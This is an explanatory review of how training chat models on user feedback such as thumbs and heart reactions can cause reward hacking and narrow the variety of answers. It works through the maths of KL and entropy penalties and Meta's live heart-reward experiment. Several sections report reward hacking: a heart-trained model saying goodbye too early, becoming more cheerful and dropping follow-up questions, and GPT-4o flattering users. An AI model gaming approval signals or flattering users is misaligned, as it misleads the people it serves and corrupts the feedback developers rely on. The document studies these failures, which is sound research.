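# Reward hacking from user feedback in chat models, and whether entropy penalties or required diversity prevent output collapse

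## How user feedback trains chat models, and what output collapse means

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Meta AI partly on signals from users, who press a thumbs-up, leave a heart, pick one of two answers or come back the following week. One hypothesis is that these signals reward a few surface features, and that training makes those features more and more common until the answers share the same phrases, the same tone and the same handful of ideas. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a version of this hypothesis in its preliminary diagnosis, which traces a loss of variety in machine-written stories to implicit preference signals that training exploits and then amplifies.

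Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is an entropy penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for concentrating probability on a few outputs (most papers call this an "entropy bonus"). The other is to require variety, either with a training reward that depends on a group of answers together or with a procedure that forces different answers when the user asks. Whether either can work depends on when in training the outputs narrow and why.

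### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's post-training as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from several sources.

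Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The developer shows the model a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. SFT doesn't need to involve users, but it can still narrow the range of a model's answers if only a few people wrote the examples.

Preference training adds judgments of which answers are better. Usually the developer first trains a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the standard recipe as Meta used it for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. An annotator sees two answers to the same conversation x and chooses one. The reward model r gives each a score, and training minimises

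−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores amount to a coin toss; a lead of one point means that the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Minimising the loss pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The model in training, or policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it has seen, developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's distribution departs from that of an earlier reference model:

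average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL term is the average, over answers the policy writes, of log(policy probability ÷ reference probability). Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its answers with "Great question!" The KL term is about 0.5 for a policy that does so half the time and about 2.2 for one that does so 99% of the time. The factor β sets how heavily this term counts against the reward. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert describes this penalty as the main tool used in practice against over-optimizing a reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference but does not necessarily keep its answers varied, because a policy that stays close to a narrow reference is narrow too.

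Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of answers to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Pipelines often combine the methods. For example, Nie and colleagues ran SFT, then a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, then reinforcement learning for engagement.

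### Where users enter, and how they differ from annotators

OpenAI describes using user feedback both to train models and to decide which ones to release. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. Before any launch, OpenAI also tests candidate models with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. User approval can therefore determine which model OpenAI releases, even if that model wasn't trained on it.

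In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They had first compared several signals with retention, defined as whether a user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. A heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These are correlations across users, so earning more hearts might not make anyone stay. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model directly.

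Paid annotators work under different conditions from users. Those in Nie and colleagues' pipeline saw the character's description and the conversation so far, ranked alternative answers, flagged needless refusals and templated phrases, and rewrote bad replies. Users give feedback by pressing a button, and they rarely do. Han and colleagues put the share of messages that receive a heart at about 0.1%. Users typically see one answer with no alternative to compare it to, follow no guidelines and may be toying with the system. They also seldom reward a refusal, even when refusing is right.

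The timing of thumbs-ups also skews the signal. Nie and colleagues found that users give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give one at the end of a chat, when they are saying thank you or good night. For reasons like these, Nie and colleagues judged such models unfit as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used predicted thumbs-ups, and predictions of whether the user would write again within ten minutes, only to help rank candidate answers for SFT.

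Paid ratings are also noisy. When three annotators judged the same pairs, Nie and colleagues' simplest reward models agreed with one annotator's label 59 to 60% of the time, barely better than before training. Against labels on which all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Still, a developer can rewrite the guidelines for annotators but can't issue any to the public. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training for approval also creates an incentive to manipulate whichever users are susceptible.

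### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward in ways that don't serve what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a developer might want a cooking assistant to give recipes that turn out well, but train it on thumbs-ups, which people give while reading, before they have cooked anything. Suppose plain recipes get a thumbs-up 4% of the time, and recipes that open with "My grandmother swore by this one" get one 6% of the time. Training teaches the assistant to add that opening, which raises its score by half without making the food any better.

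Suppose training also cuts the resting time from the bread recipes, because short recipes look easier, and the loaves come out worse than before. This fits the first formal definition of reward hacking, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "poor" as a true reward below that of a base policy, which here is the assistant before training on thumbs. By that standard the worse bread is hacking, while the grandmother is only clutter. The looser sense is more common in talk about chat models, but the strict one is useful because it requires evidence of harm.

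A closely related problem is over-optimisation, in which, as Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes it, pursuing a proxy first improves the true objective and then damages it. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, an over-optimised model keeps earning high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users need.

### Three ways for feedback to accumulate

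"Cumulative" feedback can refer to several different processes, the simplest of which is repeated training. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of their model. After launch, they used new conversations with each deployed version to train the next reward model and the next policy. More rounds of training don't necessarily increase reward hacking. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated truth, though gains levelled off after three rounds.

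Developers also train a model on its own outputs. In Nie and colleagues' version, candidate models write several answers to a real user's prompt, the reward model picks the best, and that answer becomes an SFT example if it scores above a threshold. A habit already present in these answers can then strengthen through imitation alone.

Feedback can also build up within a single conversation. The model's parameters stay fixed during the chat, but it generates each answer from text that includes its earlier replies and any praise from the user. Models strongly copy the style of earlier turns, and training can make them copy it more. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attributed the rise to emojis in the conversation histories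 used as prompts.

### Output collapse and its neighbours

Output collapse means that a model's answers to the same or similar prompts become much less varied. Researchers mostly call this "mode collapse", as in Conjecture's 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, or "diversity collapse". If the cooking assistant collapsed, it might suggest an omelette ninety of the hundred times it was asked what to make for dinner.

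Model collapse is different from output collapse. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. When each model in a series trains on text generated by earlier ones, later models lose the rarer parts of the original data, even if no reward is involved. Flattery is also separate from output collapse, because a model can flatter every user in a different way, praising one person's poem and another's business plan. So is a single verbal habit. An assistant might mention a grandmother before each of a thousand recipes, but the recipes themselves can still differ.

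### Measuring variety with five answers

The crudest measure of diversity is the share of phrases that are distinct. For example, a model might answer "What should I cook tonight?" five times, with "Make an omelette" twice and "Fry some beaten eggs", "Bake a salmon" and "Order a pizza" once each. These answers contain eleven two-word sequences, nine of them distinct, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82.

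Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outputs. It is zero when one output is certain and at most 2.32 bits for five answers. The result depends on what counts as the same output. The five answers have an entropy of 1.92 bits when grouped by exact wording, but 1.37 bits when grouped by dish, with three answers naming eggs and one each naming salmon and pizza. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also groups by meaning, labelling generated stories and computing the entropy of the labels.

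Embedding distance doesn't require hand-made labels. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The measure is the average distance between pairs of answers. For simplicity, suppose two answers have distance 0 if they name the same dish and 1 otherwise. Seven of the ten pairs name different dishes, so the average distance is 0.70.

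*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines a measure that converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of distinct answers. The calculation puts the similarity of every pair of answers in a square table, divides each entry by the number of answers, and takes the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise how the answers cluster. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. In the toy case, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of the dishes, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the score is 2.59, which means the five answers are as varied as about two and a half completely different ones.

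Two more sets show how far the measures can diverge. The first expresses one idea in five ways: "Make an omelette", "Fry some beaten eggs", "Whisk eggs into a pan", "Eggs, folded with cheese", "Omelettes never fail". The second contains five different ideas that all follow the same sentence pattern: "You could make omelettes", "You could bake salmon", "You could order pizza", "You could boil pasta", "You could roast chicken".

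| Set of answers | Distinct phrases | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over dishes | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.82 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 2.59 |
| One idea, five wordings | 1.00 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five ideas, one mould | 0.73 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 5 |

The set that offers only eggs is the most varied of the three by phrase count. Real models' outputs can also become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training and found that on story prompts, the reasoning version's phrase-based score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

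This matters especially for entropy penalties, which usually act on the model's next-token probabilities. A model can keep those probabilities spread out by repeatedly rewording a single idea.

Measures of diversity in meaning also have faults. Friedman and Dieng point out that average distance levels off as variety grows. Going from five dishes of three kinds, split two, two and one, to five different dishes raises it only from 0.8 to 1.0, while the Vendi score rises from 2.9 to 5. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 embedding-based measures capture the number of categories, the evenness of the spread and the difference between categories. Several measures did better on all three than average distance, the most popular one. Embeddings can also miss structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories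 converged in their emotional arc and type of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity. A random set of sentences also scores as diverse on any of these measures, so *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) says that quality must also be judged.

### What would confirm the hypothesis

The hypothesis is a causal chain, so finding that a model is flattering or narrow is not enough to confirm it. The cleanest evidence would come from comparing two copies of a model that differ only in how much weight training gave to user feedback. The copy trained with more weight on feedback should show more of some behaviour, such as the grandmother opening. That behaviour should earn more thumbs-up ratings but leave users no better off, or worse off, on a measure that was not used in training, such as whether the bread rose.

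The reward hacking must then reduce variety. Answers to the same prompt should become more similar in meaning when quality is held equal, and they should diversify again when the developer stops rewarding the behaviour. If variety had already disappeared after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference signal, the example answers would be the more likely cause. Losing only wrong answers would do no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues also measure diversity among correct answers only. A model that learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to flatter each user differently would be reward hacking, but it would count as evidence against output collapse.

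## Why repeated training on feedback can narrow answers in theory

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty can be derived mathematically, and it often produces a much narrower range of answers than the starting model. This can happen even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

### The distribution that training aims at

Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and r(y) for the reward of an answer y. For a given prompt, the objective is the average, over answers the policy writes, of

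r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this standard result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to ask whether the target π* is varied. If it isn't, better data and more computing power only bring the policy closer to a narrow target.

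Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. A log-odds of 0 is a 50/50 split, 1 is 73/27, and 5 is 99.3/0.7. Suppose the cooking assistant initially suggests omelettes and salmon equally often, the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The log-odds are then 0 + 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the training objective is highest when the split is 73% omelettes and 27% salmon.

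### Small gaps and weak penalties

The target ratio depends exponentially on the reward gap divided by β, so it is very sensitive to β. With the same gap of 0.1, lowering β to 0.01 raises the ratio to 22,000 to one in favour of omelettes. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³. They checked the formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Under a weak penalty, the policy collapsed onto the output with the highest reward. A strong penalty spread the policy over more of the good outputs but also left more probability on bad ones.

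The effect of β depends on its size relative to the typical difference in reward between two acceptable answers. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten.

If two answers earn the same reward, the second term is zero and β has no effect on their ratio. If the reference model suggests omelettes fifteen times as often as salmon, and both earn the same reward, the target does too. Training therefore can't make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one, and any narrowness from SFT remains. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards to cancel this bias.

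The two terms can also favor different answers. In one of their examples, the reference model made one answer 6.7 times as probable as another, but the rarer answer had a reward of 1.0 and the common one only 0.75. The rarer answer gets about 20% of their combined probability at β = 0.5, 65% at β = 0.1, and practically all of it at β = 0.01. The two answers are equally probable only at β ≈ 0.13. A developer who tunes β is mostly choosing which answer dominates, and with thousands of possible answers, no single β could balance them all.

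### What happened in training runs

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, whichever number it gave. They repeated the training with different penalties and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, mostly 1, which it had favoured before training.

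This is more collapse than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so it never favours the less common number. Since only most of the runs settled on 1, something besides the target must have influenced the others.

Chance is a likely cause of this narrowing. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Every valid route earned a reward of 1, so the reward didn't favor any one of them. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, then kept losing variety until it produced only one route for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell as training continued.

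No valid route had an advantage over the others, but each update raised the probability of whichever routes the model had just sampled. These updates cancel on average, yet the random imbalances build up, much as surnames die out by chance in a small village. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the wrong routes are gone, the expected distance from an even spread never shrinks from one step to the next. The proof covers a basic training method, but many current methods subtract the average reward of a group of answers before each update, so they would make no update when every answer in the group was equally good.

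A KL penalty stopped the drift in the route-finding model. Stronger penalties left the model with more distinct routes but lower accuracy on the training problems.

The narrowing was milder when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model on real user prompts with a reward model. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered its semantic diversity from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.0 to about 3.9, which is within the margin of error, and a phrase-based measure of variety rose. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier, so a model may not collapse even if the formula's end point is collapsed.

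### How rounds add up

So far there has been only one round of training. Now suppose the developer releases the model, collects feedback, and trains again with the released model as the new reference. If the reward hasn't changed, the second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds,

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

where π_0 is the original model and ∝ means "proportional to". The omelette's small lead of 0.1 then grows with every release, assuming that each round reaches its target:

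| Rounds | Omelette/salmon, reference updated each round | Entropy (bits) | Omelette/salmon, original reference kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 50/50 |
| 1 | 73/27 | 0.84 | 73/27 |
| 2 | 88/12 | 0.53 | 73/27 |
| 3 | 95/5 | 0.28 | 73/27 |
| 5 | 99.3/0.7 | 0.06 | 73/27 |
| 10 | 99.995/0.005 | 0.001 | 73/27 |

If the developer resets the reference to the latest model after each round, five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.02. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each round, but not the total distance. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, every round has the same target and the split stays at 73/27. Whether feedback accumulates across rounds therefore depends on which reference the developer uses, and users can't see that choice.

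Some researchers have hoped to keep more variety by reversing the KL penalty, so that it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the target for this version, and it can be just as narrow. In the omelette example, the split is 71/29 after one round and, with an updated reference, 98/2 after five. The answers still narrow, but more slowly than before.

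### When the reward model is retrained

In practice, a developer would also retrain the reward model on the new feedback. Each round then has its own reward, and the log-odds after n rounds are the starting log-odds plus 1/β times the sum of the reward gaps. The outcome depends on how the gaps vary from round to round.

If users steadily prefer omelettes, the gaps add up as in the table. If they get bored of omelettes, the later gaps change sign. Three rounds that favour omelettes by 0.1 followed by two that favour salmon by 0.1 leave the split at 73/27. Later feedback can counteract the earlier narrowing if users' boredom shows up in their ratings.

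However, errors in the reward model can accumulate over repeated rounds. Suppose users like both dishes equally, but each new reward model makes an independent error, typically 0.1 in size and equally likely to favour either dish. The sum of these errors tends to move further from zero with more rounds. After 25 rounds, about half of all such models would have a split more lopsided than 97/3, some towards omelettes and others towards salmon. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of drift within a single training run, whereas here it happens between releases. Using the original model as the reference in every round prevents this drift, because each round's error then replaces the previous one instead of adding to it.

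Narrowing also leaves less data on rare answers for training the next reward model. If 0.7% of a million suggestions are salmon, and about one message in a thousand receives a heart, as Han and colleagues reported for Meta AI, then salmon suggestions receive about seven hearts. If the reward model underrates salmon, there will be little data to correct it. Retraining can also make the reward model more accurate, as in the simulations described earlier, but an accurate reward model will still score omelettes higher when users really prefer them, and the gap will still compound.

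### Why scoring answers singly misses repetition

Each answer's reward depends on that answer alone, so the hundredth omelette suggestion scores as well as the first. If omelettes score 1.0 and salmon scores 0.9, suggesting only omelettes earns an average reward of 1.0, while an even mix of the two earns 0.95. If both dishes score 1.0, suggesting only omelettes earns the same average as mixing them.

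User ratings have the same limitation. A thousand people can each like the same omelette recipe without knowing that the others got it too. Someone who asks every evening may notice the repetition, but the reward model treats a thumbs-down on the fourth omelette as a complaint about that recipe. To detect repetition, the reward has to depend on several answers together.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as a check on whether a maths answer is correct. Every policy that gives only valid answers earns the maximum average reward, including one that always repeats the same valid answer, so the reward alone does not favour variety.

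When all valid answers earn the same reward, the KL penalty determines how the target divides probability among them. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the original model with its invalid answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. For example, if a model gives three valid answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and invalid ones the other half of the time, the target approaches 20%, 44% and 36%. In theory, then, a very weak penalty is harmless in this case, because the only variety lost is among invalid answers.

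This works only if the model can represent that target. Dymetman built a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is valid if the first and last symbols match. The model's choice of last symbol depended only on the middle one, so the most reliable way to produce a valid sequence was to repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, sequences such as 0-0-0 and 1-1-1 made up 97% of its output. At β = 0.1, 0-0-0 alone made up 97%, although nine sequences were valid.

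The same model could have stayed closer to the varied target, and Dymetman attributes its drift to the training objective. But one of the alternatives he computed wrote valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model. The toy model was too limited to be both varied and correct. This tradeoff arises less often in large chat models, and he calls his conclusion a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

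Collapse also occurred in a version of the toy model that could represent the target. Early in training, the strong pull towards valid answers drove the model to a single sequence before it could spread probability over others. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty reduced the problem considerably.

These results apply most directly to tasks with a checkable answer. A heart from a user is also a yes-or-no signal, but a reward model turns hearts into graded predictions, so acceptable answers get different rewards and those differences matter again.

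### Narrowing without any reward hacking

Earlier theory had already shown that collapse can occur even when the reward is accurate. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) described "preference collapse", in which training gives almost no weight to minority preferences even though the reward model has learned them perfectly.

The formulas above show how training can narrow answers even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer the omelette to the salmon and 40% prefer the salmon. A perfect reward model of the standard kind scores the omelette higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model suggests each dish half the time and β = 0.1, the log-odds are about 4.1, so the target is 98% omelettes. At β = 1, the target would match the 60/40 split, but only because the reference is even. If the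 reference suggested omelettes 80% of the time, the target would be 86% omelettes. Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL term with one based on entropy, so that the answers would match people's preferences in proportion.

Suppose 60% of users prefer omelettes and 40% prefer salmon. If the assistant knows nothing about the user, always suggesting an omelette gives 60% of people the dish they prefer. Suggesting omelettes 60% of the time and salmon 40% of the time does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It therefore isn't obvious that the mix of suggestions should match the mix of preferences. A developer who cares only about approval of single answers should want the output to collapse to omelettes. The case for variety needs another basis, such as the interests of the minority who prefer salmon, or of users who ask for several ideas.

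This makes the hypothesis about reward hacking harder to test, because a model that becomes narrower after preference training may have learned exactly what people like. Hacking affects which answers win, for example by giving recipes that mention a grandmother an undeserved advantage, but training amplifies small advantages in the same way whether or not they are deserved.

The mechanism does not need a reward model either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses models that are repeatedly retrained on outputs that users select. For example, users of image generators often see several pictures and keep one. The paper shows that this selection implicitly trains the model on users' preferences. In the limit of many candidates per choice, each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r),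 as a round of KL-penalised training with β = 1 would.

Selection between two outputs narrows answers more slowly. Suppose the assistant suggests two dishes at random, the user picks one, and the next model imitates the picks. When the dishes differ, the user picks the omelette 60% of the time. The omelette's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

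Ferbach and colleagues also found that mixing real data into every round can stabilise the process. If half of each training set in the toy case came from the original, evenly split data, the omelette's share would level off at 55%. The original data plays the same role as a fixed reference model in reinforcement learning.

### The claim that penalties provably prevent collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seem to contradict the argument that repeated training on feedback can narrow answers. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them, using both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. In an appendix, they claim to prove that these two terms prevent mode collapse.

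The proof starts from the same formula for π*, which multiplies π_ref(y) by an exponential. The exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every possible output a non-zero probability, the best policy does too. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the model can't become deterministic.

This is correct but guarantees very little variety. A policy that suggests omelettes 99.3% of the time and salmon 0.7% of the time gives both a non-zero probability, and so does one that favours omelettes by 10⁴³ to one. Language models normally give every token some probability because of how they compute their outputs. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem and still suggest the same dish to everyone. Juneja and colleagues remark that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens.

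The guarantee is weak at the paper's own settings. Both coefficients are 0.01, and a wrong step earns 1 if it fools the other model and 0 if it doesn't. The entropy bonus effectively doubles β in the reward term. If two steps are equally likely under the reference model, but one is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail, the best policy is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely to choose the one that succeeds.

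A more useful guarantee would say how small a probability can get. The formula does supply one for a KL penalty with a fixed reference:

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp( −(highest reward − lowest reward)/β )

In the omelette example, this keeps salmon at 18% or more after one round. If the reference moves each round, the exponent grows and the floor falls to 0.3% after five rounds. If rewards span one point and β is 0.01, the floor is less than 10⁻⁴³ of the original probability after one round. Users could therefore notice the variety a KL penalty protects only when β is large relative to the spread of rewards and the reference stays fixed.

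## A live experiment that trained Meta AI on heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained the deployed Meta AI chatbot to earn heart reactions and compared three versions on live users. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, so the experiment is close to the cleanest test of whether feedback causes reward hacking. It is much less informative about output collapse.

### Three models that differ in one weight

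A Meta AI user gives a heart by holding a finger on a message and choosing the emoji. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a reward model trained on ordinary traffic could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the reply got a heart. They trained a small Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) to estimate the chance of a heart from the conversation and the reply.

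Given two replies, only one of which had received a heart, this reward model scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier chat models also correlated at 0.95 with how often users hearted those models' replies in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten specifically to earn hearts, so the correlation didn't show that the score would stay reliable once a model was trained to raise it.

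The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. Han and colleagues trained it with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness and safety models learned from annotators' choices. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the "baseline" run, 0.1 in the "moderate" run and 0.3 in the "aggressive" run. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Training ran for about 10,000 steps.

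Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The prompts for the heart reward model came from real conversations, and on these prompts training favored the answers most likely to get a heart, whether or not they were helpful.

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
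|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts from a million prompts, so a rise of 9.7% is fewer than a hundred extra hearts. The 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts. The 28% rise is much more certain, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

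Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline. On the standard scale, that would be a real but modest loss, with annotators preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The heart-trained versions also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their answers were about as long as before. Both ended replies with follow-up questions such as "How can I help you further?" roughly half as often. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues classify only this version as visibly hacking the reward, but in one of their examples, the moderate version answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a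 wonderful day.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, often one that had gone well. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, even though a farewell doesn't improve the conversation before it. A chat model trained on that reward could therefore learn to say goodbye too early.

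Choosing the best of four answers can spread a rare habit quickly. If 0.72% of answers contain a goodbye and those answers are always chosen over the others, about 2.8% of the chosen answers will contain one after a single pass. In practice, answers with goodbyes aren't always chosen, and the other rewards favor other traits, but training repeats the selection many times.

The KL penalty does little to stop this. The increase from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 0.017 to the KL term, compared with about 0.5 in the earlier example of a model that opens half its answers with "Great question!" A habit can become four times as common and add almost nothing to the penalty, as long as it remains rare overall. Han and colleagues don't give the strength of their penalty, and a stronger one might have limited the habit more.

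However, the goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2 more messages per hundred than the baseline. If each of those messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the heart rate would rise by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. The change in tone probably accounts for much of the rest. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer reply may be what people want, so it would be wrong to call the whole increase reward hacking.

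Some of the rise might also come from how the experiment counted hearts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better in a live test by changing what users ask, without answering any given prompt better. A model that stops asking questions could do this by making conversations shorter. Suppose one conversation in a hundred earns a heart and conversations last ten messages, so that 0.1% of messages get one. If conversations end after eight messages instead, the same number of hearts raises the rate by a quarter, to 0.125%, even though users are no happier. Han and colleagues report hearts per message, not per conversation or per user, so their results can't rule this out.

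### What follows for the hypothesis

The experiment gives strong evidence that training on heart reactions caused the frequent goodbyes. The three versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts, and goodbyes became more common as that weight rose. There was only one version at each weight, so chance could have affected the exact rates, but the pattern in the training data explains why this particular word spread.

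The evidence of harm is weaker. The helpfulness score was a training reward, so it isn't an independent check on whether users were better off. The baseline was also trained only for helpfulness and safety, so the other versions could be less helpful than the baseline and still be more helpful than the model they all started from. The experiment therefore doesn't establish reward hacking under the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares a model with the one before training. Still, saying goodbye to users who have just said hello probably doesn't help them.

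The experiment also doesn't show output collapse. Han and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of answers, and even in the aggressive version fewer than 3% of messages contained "bye". The more cheerful tone may have made answers more alike, but the drop in stock follow-up questions such as "How can I help you further?" may have had the opposite effect.

The experiment also covers only one cycle of training. Meta would have had to train a new reward model on conversations with the aggressive version to see whether a second cycle would make goodbyes even more common. It might not, because users probably give few hearts to a goodbye that comes too early, and "bye" could lose its advantage in the new data. If users kept rewarding it, the second cycle would start from a model that already said goodbye four times as often.

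### Lower weights and a helpfulness constraint

Han and colleagues found that trying several weights and choosing a lower one effectively limited over-optimisation. However, the moderate version got about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, but more than 60% of its increase in goodbyes and about the same drop in follow-up questions. Lowering the weight worked better for helpfulness, which fell by 0.07 points in the moderate version and 0.25 in the aggressive one.

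They also propose making helpfulness a constraint, but did not test this. Training would reward an answer for its predicted hearts only if the helpfulness model also gave it a high score. A goodbye could then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to "hello". This addresses the cause more directly than a lower weight, though it depends on the helpfulness model giving misplaced farewells low scores. Their other suggestions include better reward models and a wider set of signals, such as retention or trust.

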